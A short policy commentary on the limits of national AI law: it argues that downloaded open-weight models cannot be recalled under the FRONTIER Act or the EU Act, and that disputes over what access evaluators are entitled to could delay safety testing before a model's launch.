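American law can't recall a Chinese model once people have downloaded its weights. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would bind the developer and anyone knowingly working with it, but not an unconnected person who has a copy. The EU Act applies to powerful open models that companies offer in Europe, so the EU could fine their developers or restrict sales, but it couldn't recall downloaded copies either. This weakens the case for relying on national law alone for safety, but there is still reason to regulate the strongest American models, which usually reach a dangerous ability first.

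Even where the law applies, testers need help that is hard to define in a statute, such as model versions without safeguards, advice on getting the best performance from a new model, and engineers who will explain a strange result. The FRONTIER Act would entitle verifiers to all information "reasonably necessary" for their work, but companies could impose reasonable security restrictions, and the two sides would argue over what both phrases mean. Anthropic and OpenAI have already promised evaluators access like an employee's, yet Mowshowitz finds that they still withhold some things to protect their intellectual property. A court could order a company to open its files, but the order would probably come too late if the dispute arose in the week before a launch.
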